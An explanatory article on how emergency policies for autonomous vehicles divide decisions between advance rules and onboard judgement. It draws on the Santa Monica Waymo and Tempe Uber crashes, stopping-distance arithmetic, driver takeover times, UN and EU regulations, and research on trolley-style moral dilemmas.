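# Emergency policies for autonomous vehicles: what to decide in advance and what to leave to the vehicle

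## What an emergency policy is and when its parts are decided

An autonomous vehicle is a car, bus or lorry that drives itself for all or part of a journey. Its automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do all the driving while switched on. Its emergency policy is the set of decisions people make before a journey that strongly affect what the vehicle does in an emergency, such as when a child runs into the road, a sensor fails or a fire crew blocks the street. Some of these decisions are set out in laws, and others in software or a company's instructions to its staff.

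### A crash in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 on the morning of January 23, 2026, a nine-year-old girl got out of a car near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The car was the last of five queuing at a stop sign. She crossed the road fast, passing between the car and the large SUV ahead of it. An empty Jaguar operated by the robotaxi company Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. These facts come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States. The Board had not determined the probable cause when it published the account in March.

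Some of the decisions behind this crash had been made years earlier. Public authorities had set the speed limits, which were 15 mph beside the school and 25 mph from a point about 40 feet before the place where the vehicle hit the girl. Standards bodies had defined what an ADS is. The European Union has gone further. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles there and contains requirements for collisions, faults and police at the roadside. It does not apply in California, but it puts in writing many choices that a company would otherwise make on its own.

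Waymo's engineers made other decisions during the months or years they spent building and testing the company's fifth-generation system. For instance, they had to decide, in code or through training, how much the vehicle slows beside a queue of stopped cars and whether it should still take extra care on a street near a school once the lower speed limit no longer applies.

Minutes before the Santa Monica crash, the Waymo vehicle had let a passenger out in front of the school, so it was on that street at drop-off time. The European regulation does not count choosing a destination and waypoints as part of the driving task, but that choice can put a vehicle in a dangerous place. Remote staff can also act on this timescale when a vehicle has stopped and needs advice. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives the vehicle advice or permission but does not steer it. In Santa Monica, a Waymo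 agent in Novi, Michigan, became involved only after the collision, when the agent called 911 and later directed the vehicle to move to the kerb.

In the last few seconds, the ADS acted alone. It held the vehicle at 17 mph and then braked. The 2022 regulation gave these two kinds of work different timescales, with seconds for "tactical" functions such as lane choice and milliseconds for "operational" functions such as emergency braking. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) removed the times but kept the distinction. Operational functions now cover small, continuous corrections and immediate action to avoid a crash, while tactical functions cover planning and carrying out manoeuvres, including choosing a proper speed.

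Two assessments of the crash show why it helps to keep these layers apart. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reported that the vehicle slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that by the company's own peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. Five days after the crash, the federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into whether the vehicle had shown appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles around (*ODI Resume*, 2026). Waymo's comparison measures the braking and takes the approach as given, whereas NHTSA is investigating the approach. A good emergency policy has to cover both, since a vehicle may brake better than any person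 could and still have come down the street too fast.

### How an automated driving system works

Engineers commonly divide the work of an ADS into four steps, which the system repeats many times a second.

1. Perceiving. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) supply raw data, and software turns the data into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a type such as "pedestrian".
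2. Predicting. The system estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds.
3. Planning. A part called the planner compares possible paths and speeds and picks one.
4. Acting. The system sends commands to the steering, brakes and accelerator, and where needed to the horn and lights.

An error at one step carries into the next. If the first step labels a child as a cardboard box, the planner may choose an action that would be sound if the object were a box. In a review of the field, *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet*, Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues (2023) found that researchers trace the main shortcomings of these vehicles to how they understand the scene and decide what to do in it.

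Waymo reports that its system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV. Before then, the system could not detect her, and only prediction could have helped, by treating a line of stopped cars outside a school as a place where a child might appear. The European regulation requires an ADS to show "anticipatory behaviour" towards pedestrians and cyclists, including those hidden by an obstacle. People have to decide long beforehand how much the vehicle should slow down for a child who may not be there, because the ADS can only apply the weight its makers gave to that possibility.

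Systems also differ in whether they rely on a person in the seat. The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard with six levels. At Levels 0 to 2 a person drives, with varying amounts of help. At Level 3 the ADS does all the driving in certain conditions, but a person must be ready to resume when it sends a takeover request. At Level 4 the ADS still drives only in certain conditions, but nobody has to stand by, and at Level 5 it has no such limit on conditions. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, points out that the levels describe a vehicle's features, not the vehicle itself. The guide also distinguishes trips on which safety depends on a person driving when prompted from trips on which only reaching the destination depends on it.

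The step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters most for an emergency policy because it changes who carries out the fallback, meaning what happens when the ADS can no longer drive normally. *Levels of Automation*, from the carmakers' trade association Alliance for Automotive Innovation, gives the example of a snowstorm, in which a Level 3 system may alert the driver to resume driving. According to the table of roles in Simmons & Simmons' *Level of Driving Automation*, the Level 3 user must respond in good time and determine whether and how to bring the vehicle to a safe state. At Level 4 the ADS does this itself. In a safe state, the vehicle is stable and usually stopped. Older texts call this a "minimal risk condition", and the United Nations rules of 2026 call it a "mitigated risk condition".

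The UN rules make the same distinction under other names. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the security-software firm AUTOCRYPT, a feature of type ADSF-1 needs a fallback user and one of type ADSF-2 does not. An ADSF-1 feature must check that the user is ready before it hands over, and if nobody responds it must bring the vehicle to a mitigated risk condition by itself. So a company that relies on a fallback user still needs a plan for when that person doesn't respond, for example because they are asleep. A proposal from SAE, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), would make clear that both types must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules.

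A person in the driver's seat of the Jaguar would hardly have had time to respond to a takeover request between the girl's appearance and the impact. SAE International accordingly assigns crash avoidance to the ADS at Levels 3 to 5, and human fallback is for emergencies that develop slowly enough for a person to take over.

The "certain conditions" in these definitions are called the operational design domain, which covers the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances in which an ADS is meant to drive. Loose descriptions of Level 4 sometimes omit this limit. Dong and colleagues, for example, describe Level 4 vehicles as driving without supervision "under all conditions", which in SAE's scheme would be Level 5. Under the European regulation, the manufacturer sets the boundaries, and the ADS must recognise rain, snow, fog, light, time of day, lane markings and the type of road, and must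 anticipate when it is about to leave its domain. Setting these boundaries is already a decision about emergencies. A company that excludes snow doesn't need a policy for driving through a blizzard, but it does need one for snow that starts during a trip.

### Four kinds of emergency

Regulators tend to sort situations by how they test them. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* describes UN guidance that covers nominal, critical and failure situations, and the European regulation has a similar scheme with a separate category for the edge of the operational design domain. Sorting situations by what the vehicle can still achieve is more useful for deciding what it should do, and gives four kinds of situation.

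An *imminent collision* is one that the vehicle can still prevent, for example when a child steps out from behind a van and there is room to stop. The European regulation requires the ADS to detect the risk of such a collision and respond by braking or steering, but doesn't specify which.

In an *unavoidable collision*, the vehicle can affect only how the impact happens. For example, a load could drop from a lorry close in front, with a barrier on one side and a motorcyclist on the other. The extreme form is a forced choice between victims, which philosophers call the trolley problem. Most cases are simpler. In Santa Monica, the impact became certain at some moment, and from then on braking could only make it gentler. Investigators still have to settle, among other things, whether a slower approach would have kept the collision avoidable.

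The third kind is *a fault or a situation that the vehicle cannot handle*. For example, a camera may fail, or a vehicle that was not designed for fog may encounter it. The European regulation treats faults and the limits of the domain under separate headings, but a serious fault and an exit from the domain lead to the same response, a manoeuvre that brings the vehicle to a safe stop. The difficult part is often detecting the situation, because a fallback is no use until the vehicle does so. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reported a recall of Waymo vehicles after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites.

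At *an emergency scene run by police or fire crews*, the vehicle may be working perfectly and in no danger of hitting anything. A police officer might, for example, wave traffic onto the wrong side of the road to get it past a burning car. The officer has authority over the street and knows things the vehicle's sensors cannot detect, so the vehicle may be right to cross a line it must otherwise never cross. The European regulation lists police officers and emergency vehicles under ordinary driving, alongside roadworks and congestion, which is reasonable for a test programme because any city vehicle will meet them. An emergency policy has to treat them separately, because the vehicle must follow instructions that its makers could not write down in advance.

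One event can involve several kinds of emergency in turn. The crash in Santa Monica began as an imminent collision and became an unavoidable one, and afterwards the vehicle stayed at the kerb until the police arrived.

### Deciding without seeing the case

People can deliberate about an emergency only before or after it, and beforehand they have plenty of time and often use it. The UN's vehicle forum adopted its rules for automated driving on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) called them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. Canada's delegate recalled that the work had started a decade earlier, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Even so, the rules leave much of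 the deciding to manufacturers. Japan's delegate explained, in a later GlobalAutoRegs session report, that the rules rely less on pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, on monitoring in service and on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Deliberation afterwards is slow too. Waymo issued a software recall in 2025 over how its vehicles behaved around school buses. Chen (2026) reported in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that in November 2026 the regulator was looking into whether the fix had worked.

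People who plan for emergencies in advance cannot foresee each particular case. Waymo's engineers could know that children run out near schools, but not about this girl and this Suburban. Investigators can study her path on video from the school's camera and the vehicle's own, but what they learn can only help in future cases. Only the ADS can respond as the emergency happens, and it has no time to get outside help.

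Human drivers don't have to file an emergency policy, even though they have no time to deliberate either. Autonomous vehicles differ partly because many of them run the same system. One driver's bad habit affects one car, but NHTSA estimated that 3,067 vehicles ran the system involved in Santa Monica. A poor decision about school streets would affect all of them, as would a correction.

For any single choice in an emergency, the writer of a policy has three ways of dealing with it:

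- A *fixed rule* is an instruction set in advance that the vehicle applies without weighing alternatives.
- A *default with exceptions* is an instruction set in advance that gives way only under listed conditions.
- *Onboard judgement* is the vehicle's own choice among possible actions, which it makes by computing or learning which is best at that moment.

The European regulation uses all three for one manoeuvre. A fixed rule requires an ADS to bring the vehicle to a safe stop when it reaches the boundary of its operational design domain. While stopping, the system should by default aim to slow by no more than 4.0 metres per second squared, with an exception if the system or the vehicle has a severe failure. The vehicle must stop in the "safest possible place", given the traffic and the road, and the regulation leaves the choice of place to onboard judgement because regulators can't specify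 it in advance for each street.

A fixed rule requires no deliberation in the moment and an inspector can check it, but it also applies in cases its author never imagined. Onboard judgement can fit the case, though only as the ADS perceives it, and people will find it harder to predict what the vehicle will do. A default with exceptions falls between the two, and how well it works depends on the list of exceptions. The European regulation limits how sharply a vehicle with standing passengers may brake or turn, then adds that it "might be appropriate" to exceed the limits in situations such as emergency operations. An exception that loose leaves the choice to onboard judgement unless the manufacturer writes down which emergencies count. All three approaches also depend on perception, because a rule to stop for a school bus achieves nothing if the ADS does not detect the bus.

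## Working out how much time an emergency leaves

Who can make a decision in an emergency depends on how much time is available. This time budget runs from the first detectable sign of danger to the last moment at which acting still helps. Two formulas give a first estimate of it.

### Time to collision and stopping distance

*Time to collision* is how long a vehicle will take to reach something if nothing changes course or speed:

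time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed

*Stopping distance* is how far the vehicle travels before it stands still. It covers some ground at full speed during the delay before the brakes work, and more while it slows down:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

Suppose a pedestrian is standing 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared (m/s²). The car covers 13.9 metres each second, so the time to collision is 1.4 seconds. Once the brakes are applied, the car needs 12.1 metres to stop. If a system takes 0.2 seconds to react, the car travels 2.8 metres before braking and stops after about 15 metres, 5 metres short of the pedestrian. If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car would travel 20.8 metres in that time, so it reaches the pedestrian before the driver brakes.

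Not all of the 1.4 seconds is available for deciding. The car must start braking while it still has 12.1 metres left, and it reaches that point after only 0.57 seconds. Put generally:

time left before braking must start = time to collision − speed ÷ (2 × deceleration)

Braking later than this still reduces the speed of the impact. If the car in the example starts to brake after one second, it hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h instead of 50. A policy therefore has to account for two deadlines, an early one for avoiding the crash and a slightly later one for making it less severe.

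Speed affects both. At 30 km/h, with the same pedestrian and the same gap, the car can wait 1.9 seconds before braking, so even the driver who needs 1.5 seconds to start braking stops in time. Deciding in advance that the vehicle should drive at 30 km/h on that street gives the ADS more than three times as long to respond.

The formulas leave out several factors. A car doesn't always have to stop, because arriving half a second later may give a walking pedestrian time to clear its path. Wet roads and extra weight lengthen the braking distance. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2014) gives stopping times from 100 km/h of three seconds for a passenger car and eight for a loaded tractor-trailer. Goodall adds that truly safe travel would require accurate predictions of what other vehicles will do throughout that time, which he considers impossible in close traffic.

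### Where a machine's time goes

The 0.2 seconds in the example is an invented figure. In a real vehicle, each of the four steps from perceiving to acting adds to the delay. The sensors often have to detect an object more than once, because a single snapshot doesn't show which way it is moving. After the planner has chosen a response, the brakes need time to build force. Engineers may also add a deliberate wait so the system can check that the danger is real.

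One reason to wait before acting is that false alarms are dangerous too. Goodall describes a driver who approaches a stopped queue at high speed and moves into an empty turning lane at the last moment. Until then, the manoeuvre looks exactly like the start of a rear-end crash. An automated vehicle that took evasive action every time would do so many times a day, and might surprise the driver behind each time.

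Cooper and Levy (2022), in *Fast or Accurate?*, argue that better engineering can't fully remove this conflict. They treat the vehicle as a distributed system, in which several computers each hold their own data and have to agree on a common picture. One camera may have a pedestrian in view before another does, and reconciling their data takes time. They borrow a comparison from a classic computing paper, in which a group of photographers tries to piece together one picture of a sky full of migrating birds. The photographers may count some birds twice if they hurry, but working carefully takes longer.

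Many everyday systems can consistently put either speed or accuracy first. A social network favours speed and sometimes shows comments in the wrong order, while a cash machine makes the customer wait until it has the correct balance. Cooper and Levy think that a vehicle needs something more like "a movable dial". It has time to take another look at a distant figure on an empty country road, but on a busy city street an extra half-second spent making certain could be fatal. The right setting depends largely on the time budget, so the same vehicle may need different settings within one journey.

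### The Tempe crash, second by second

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its own ADS hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the vehicle's data.

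| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the ADS did |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 35.1 | Starts to speed up because the speed limit has risen |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Detects the woman by radar, about 350 feet away, and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Detects an unknown object by lidar and predicts that it will stay still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Classifies her as a vehicle, standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Predicts that this "vehicle" will travel along the next lane |
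| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, standing still, and a moment later as one travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Detects an unknown object partly in the SUV's lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Recognises a bicycle directly in its path, can no longer steer around it, and begins to suppress braking |
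| 0.2 | 40.5 | Ends the suppression, sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Disengages as the operator takes the steering wheel |

The ADS took 4.4 of its 5.6 seconds to recognise an emergency. Its computers worked quickly, producing a new prediction every few tenths of a second, but the predictions were wrong because of how Uber had designed the software. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it couldn't work out that the woman was crossing the road. It could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only for someone it had tracked steadily as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. Uber could have foreseen such a case, because its vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times and it trained its operators to expect jaywalkers.

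The system then spent one more second on what Uber called action suppression. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking more abrupt than 5 m/s² per second. In an emergency, the system held off braking for one second while it verified the hazard and looked for another path, unless the operator took over sooner. Uber told the NTSB that it feared false alarms would set off extreme manoeuvres. The system didn't alert the operator when the second began. If it could still avoid the crash when the second ended, it braked as hard as its limits allowed. If it couldn't, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, because Uber didn't allow it to brake hard only to make a crash less severe.

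The stopping formula gives a rough idea of how much difference that second made. When the suppression began, the SUV was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Police tests on that road showed that it could brake at about 9 m/s², which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if full braking had begun instantly. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the SUV would probably still have hit her, but at much less than 39 mph. Uber's limit on abrupt braking also meant that the ADS needed 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to its permitted maximum, and it had only 1.2 seconds left.

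The SUV had left the factory with Volvo's own emergency braking system. Uber switched it off during testing, partly because the radars of the two companies' systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk, with its system warning the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braking 1.4 seconds before. In 17 cases, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it overstates how well the system would perform. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a moving dummy and found that the standard car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

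Volvo's system also waited before braking, but it warned the driver at the start of the wait and braked hard 1.1 seconds later. Uber's system did neither. A deliberate delay can be reasonable if someone has decided what happens during and after it.

After the crash, Uber shortened the suppression period in stages and then removed it. By its own account, hard braking caused by false emergencies did not increase. Uber had also improved the software's tracking in the meantime, so the earlier version may have needed the suppression period more. Even so, engineers can test whether a fear of false alarms is justified.

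### Who should set the trade-off

Cooper and Levy use the Tempe crash as their main example. They say the ADS failed for over six seconds to resolve conflicting sensor readings about whether a pedestrian was there. The NTSB recorded 5.6 seconds, and its record doesn't quite fit this description. The ADS always settled on a prediction, and until the last second and a half every prediction put the woman outside the SUV's path. It was already acting on these predictions, so reaching them faster wouldn't have saved her.

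Their suggested remedy is still sound. They argue that with no other cars on the road, the vehicle could have slowed down while it identified the object. Constantly changing classifications are themselves a reason for caution. Slowing gently does little harm if nothing is there, and it lengthens the time budget if something is. So a policy can require strong evidence for full braking and much weaker evidence for slowing gently.

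Their larger point is that engineers usually choose these settings deep in the software, although people outside the company bear much of the risk. Choosing a threshold of 7 m/s² or a wait of one second means weighing the danger of hitting somebody against the danger of braking unnecessarily. Arizona had no process for reviewing applications to test automated vehicles, so no official had occasion to ask about Uber's settings. At the federal level, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA's strongest power is to order a recall afterwards.

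Cooper and Levy leave the choice of setting open, but they want computer scientists to build tools that show regulators how a given vehicle makes the trade-off, both before approval and after a crash. Without such tools, they warn, a manufacturer could blame a careless bug on the unavoidable trade-off. They reject the objection that this would hold back innovation, arguing that manufacturers' legal duty to make safe vehicles encouraged seat belts and airbags.

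Regulators can also set part of the trade-off from outside, without examining the software. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) maintains international rules for vehicles. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car along a motorway while the person in the driver's seat does something else. The United Nations lists 57 parties to it. In a later version of the regulation, UNECE defines when the system must avoid hitting a slower car that cuts in ahead:

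time to collision > closing speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds

The first part is the time taken up by braking at 6 m/s², as in the formula for the illustrative pedestrian. The remaining 0.35 seconds has to cover everything else. Time is measured from the moment the other car's front wheel is 30 centimetres over the lane marking, and the duty applies only if the car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that. At a closing speed of 36 km/h, the system must therefore prevent any such crash if it has more than about 1.2 seconds.

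This lets engineers divide the time between sensing, classifying and planning as they like, while the public authority decides how long the whole process may take. It seems better than legal limits on each delay, which would soon be out of date. But it works only for situations that regulators can describe precisely. The regulation also relies on models of human drivers to decide which crashes count as preventable, as *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains.

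### How long people need to resume control

A system that gives its driver a warning has to keep driving until the driver responds. Regulation No. 157 allows ten seconds for the driver to respond to a takeover request, which it calls a "transition demand". The warning must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still doesn't resume control, the system carries out a "minimum risk manoeuvre". British officials have questioned whether ten seconds is long enough for a driver to take over safely.

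Estimates of how long a driver needs to resume control vary widely, depending on what researchers count as resuming control. In Tempe, about 19 minutes before the crash, the ADS warned the operator that it was disengaging, and she took manual control three seconds later. This single case shows only how soon she was driving. Cooper and Levy, citing a study led by Myra Blanco for the US Department of Transportation, put the average time to fully regain control at 17 seconds. At 60 mph, a car covers more than a quarter of a mile in that time.

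Goodall draws on American road design guidance, which recommends giving drivers 200 to 400 metres, or 7 to 14 seconds, to perceive and react to an unusual situation at 100 km/h. Those figures are for people who are already driving, so someone who was reading a moment earlier should not be expected to react faster. Goodall concludes that a driver may be unable to assess an emergency in time and that the vehicle would have to keep control.

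Cooper and Levy apply the 17-second figure to Tempe and suggest that the operator, with only about six seconds, could hardly have taken over. The NTSB, however, calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The two views can be reconciled because the operator's job was to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel, so she should not have needed time to regain her attention.

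In fact she was streaming a television show on her phone. While the SUV was moving, she spent 34 percent of her time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB attributes this to "automation complacency", people's tendency to stop checking a system that rarely fails, which grows stronger as the system improves. The estimate of 2 to 4 seconds is therefore right for an attentive person, but the people writing a policy can't assume that the person will be attentive.

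A policy also shouldn't rely on an average response time, since some people will take far longer. Someone choosing a transition period needs to know how long the slowest drivers take and what the vehicle will do if a driver never responds.

Regulation No. 157 deals with part of this by monitoring the driver. The system must request a takeover if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must also find at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. If it doesn't, it warns the driver and must request a takeover within 15 seconds. With the ten seconds for the transition, up to 55 seconds can pass between a sleeping driver's last sign of wakefulness and the start of the minimum risk manoeuvre. At 60 km/h the car covers more than 900 metres in that time, and the ADS has to handle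 whatever it meets on the way.

Sensor range also limits how much warning the system can give. The original regulation capped speed at 60 km/h and required sensors to reach at least 46 metres ahead. A car at that speed covers 46 metres in under three seconds. To give a ten-second warning about an obstacle, the system would have to detect it from 167 metres away, or from 361 metres at 130 km/h, the maximum in the later version. A takeover request can therefore help with events that the system anticipates from a map, but not with an obstacle that the sensors detect only when the car has almost reached it.

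### Who can decide in the time left

A policy should not count on an occupant when an emergency leaves less than about ten seconds, although someone who happens to be looking may still respond well. Even a willing driver can interfere at the wrong moment. Regulation No. 157 lets the system delay handing over control during an emergency manoeuvre until the immediate risk of a collision has passed.

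Remote staff need longer to respond than an occupant does, because they have to receive the alert, open the video and understand a scene they haven't been watching, and the connection adds a delay. If an emergency leaves too little time for an occupant, it therefore leaves too little for remote staff as well. If it leaves between ten seconds and a few minutes, remote staff can help only if the vehicle can stop or wait safely in the meantime. Once the vehicle has stopped in a safe place, there is effectively much more time to respond.

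The boundaries between the time bands below are approximate because they shift with speed, weather, the vehicle's weight and the state of the person concerned. One event can also pass through several bands.

| Time left | Example | Who can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 seconds | A child runs out from between parked cars | Only the ADS, within rules and limits that people set beforehand |
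| 2 to 10 seconds | A load falls from a lorry some way ahead | The ADS. A person who is already watching the road may be able to step in, but the policy should work without them |
| 10 seconds to minutes | Fog thickens towards the limit of what the ADS can handle | The ADS, or an occupant whom it has warned and whose alertness it monitors. Remote staff can help if the vehicle can wait safely |
| Longer | The vehicle has stopped safely at a closed road | Remote staff, occupants, police or fire crews, while the ADS keeps the vehicle where it is |

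## What deliberation in advance can and cannot settle

When an emergency leaves less than two seconds to react, people can influence the vehicle only through decisions they made earlier. Engineers make those decisions even if they never discuss ethics. If they program a vehicle to brake and always stay in its lane, they have decided that it will hit anyone in that lane it can't stop for, even if the next lane is empty. Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) point out in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* that a simple rule like this fixes a car's ethics in advance just as much as an elaborate system does.

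The case for thinking hard beforehand is that designers have time and help that a driver in a crash lacks. The driver is alone, probably frightened, and acts on whatever she happened to notice. Designers can study crash records, test responses in simulation, consult lawyers and doctors, correct each other and change their minds. In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, Nyholm and Smids (2016) argue that companies have a duty to use this advantage, because some collisions are unavoidable and a company that makes no plans for them knowingly gives up its responsibility to control what happens in traffic.

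They illustrate this with a self-driving car carrying five passengers. A heavy truck leaves its lane and comes straight at the car. If the car stays on course, the collision will kill all five. The car can avoid the truck only by swerving onto the pavement, where it would kill an elderly pedestrian. Designers could think about this case for years and still might not arrive at an answer.

### How a crash differs from the trolley problem

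The truck case resembles the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can pull a switch and send the trolley down a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In another, the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people accept pulling the switch and reject pushing the man, although each saves five people and kills one. Philosophers have long tried to explain the difference, and several writers have suggested that their work could guide the programming of cars. Nyholm and Smids think it is a poor guide, because programming a car differs from the trolley cases in who decides, who has to answer for the decision and what anyone can know.

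A vehicle's makers decide as a group, long before any emergency, and need the agreement of regulators and of the public who will share the road. They can consider anything relevant, including whether a rule would make people afraid to walk beside traffic, whereas the person at the switch in a trolley problem decides alone, on the spot, and may consider only the facts given. The philosopher Jason Millar has proposed letting owners choose how their own cars behave in a crash. Nyholm and Smids reply that people would still have to agree to give owners that choice, and that cars with different settings would be harder to coordinate and therefore less safe.

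Trolley stories also leave out questions of responsibility, such as who let the trolley run away and whether a bystander has the right to touch the switch. The philosopher Allen Wood has objected that these questions would be decisive in real life, since railway operators have duties and the law forbids strangers to tamper with the switches. Nyholm and Smids don't think this makes the stories useless for philosophy. But a company that sells cars can't set responsibility aside, because after a serious crash people will want to know who was at fault, and some will suspect whoever chose the program.

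Uncertainty makes the biggest practical difference. In the trolley problem, everyone knows exactly who will die. In the truck case, the car doesn't know how heavy the truck is, whether its driver will brake in the last half-second, how slippery the road is or whether the pedestrian will step aside. A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much depends on such things. Suppose each of the five passengers has a 40 percent chance of dying in the head-on collision, and the pedestrian has a 90 percent chance of dying if the car swerves:

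expected deaths if the car stays on course = 5 × 0.4 = 2.0

expected deaths if the car swerves = 1 × 0.9 = 0.9

Someone who only wants to minimise deaths would swerve. But if the truck brakes just before the impact, each passenger's risk of death might fall to 10 percent. Staying on course would then lead to 0.5 expected deaths, and swerving would be the worse choice. So the decision depends on an estimate that the car has no time to check.

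Even a perfect estimate would not settle how much risk to the pedestrian is morally acceptable. Many people might refuse to kill him for certain to save five passengers. Nyholm and Smids ask whether they would accept a 10 percent or a 1 percent chance of killing him, and suspect that many would accept the 1 percent chance. The trolley problem does not help answer this question because its outcomes are all certain.

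Nyholm and Smids's argument is stronger on uncertainty than on the number of people deciding. A committee still has to decide whether the car should swerve, and it may well care about the difference between diverting a danger and using someone to block it. They claim only that the trolley literature is not a particularly good place to start, so their argument does not rule out borrowing from it.

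### What people choose in a hurry and at leisure

If slow decisions are better than fast ones, it helps to know whether time changes what people choose. Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*. For their first study, they recruited 807 people in the United States and showed them drawings of an autonomous vehicle that is about to kill a pedestrian and can avoid this only by swerving and killing its single passenger. Participants imagined being the passenger, the pedestrian or an onlooker, and had either five seconds or thirty to choose what the vehicle should be programmed to do.

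Among people in a hurry, 21.5 percent chose to sacrifice the pedestrian, compared with 36.5 percent of those with more time. Most people in both groups spared the pedestrian, but those with more time came closer to valuing the two lives equally. A second study reversed the starting position, so that the vehicle would kill its passenger unless it swerved. This made no significant difference, and the effect of time pressure appeared again.

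The survey software couldn't enforce the time limits, so the researchers dropped people in the hurried group who took longer than seven seconds and people in the other group who answered sooner. That removed almost a quarter of the sample. People who answer quickly when they don't have to may differ from people who take their time, so some of the gap between the groups may come from who was left in each.

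Sütfeld and colleagues came closer to real driving by using virtual-reality headsets to put participants in the driver's seat of a simulated car on a suburban road. Two obstacles, drawn at random from a set of objects, animals and people, appeared ahead, one in each lane, and the participant had to choose which to hit. Each person did this nine times in each condition. The researchers found that a simple model that gives each kind of obstacle a single value described the choices well. But the choices became less consistent under severe time pressure, and the researchers count this in favour of leaving such decisions to algorithms.

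Sütfeld and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Suter and Hertwig in which some people had to answer within eight seconds and others had to think for three minutes first. In the hardest cases, such as the footbridge dilemma, the hurried group was less willing to sacrifice one person to save several. So time pressure affects which answers people give as well as how steady those answers are.

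People's choices can also depend on whether they read about a dilemma or act in a simulation of it. In one study of the footbridge case, only about 10 percent of people who read the story endorsed pushing the man, but up to 70 percent pushed him in virtual reality. The gap seems to be much smaller for traffic dilemmas. *How does the method change what we measure?* found largely the same choices in virtual reality and written surveys. Surveys about crashes are therefore more useful than the footbridge result would suggest, although participants in virtual reality face no real danger.

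### Whether the slow answer deserves more authority

None of these experiments shows that the slow answers are right. How much to trust them depends partly on where the fast ones come from. The psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues describe two competing systems, a quick one driven by emotion and a slower one that reasons. If they are correct, extra time allows reasoning to override a gut reaction. Fiery Cushman, another psychologist, instead distinguishes a quick system that relies on values people have learned to attach to actions, such as "pushing someone is bad", from a slow one that predicts outcomes. On his account, the slow system is only as good as its predictions, which are poor in the seconds before a crash. A designer who dismisses people's reluctance to steer at a bystander as mere emotion may therefore be ignoring something those people have learned.

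Extra time also doesn't remove bias. In the first study by Frank and colleagues, 32.4 percent of those who imagined being the passenger chose to sacrifice the pedestrian, compared with 22.8 percent of those who imagined being the pedestrian. The researchers found no sign that more time changed this gap. The gap shouldn't be exaggerated. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* points out that most people favoured sacrificing the passenger even when they took the passenger's perspective. But a company whose staff and customers mostly ride in cars might favour passengers for years without noticing. Including pedestrians and cyclists in the discussion would probably reduce this bias more than prolonging the discussion.

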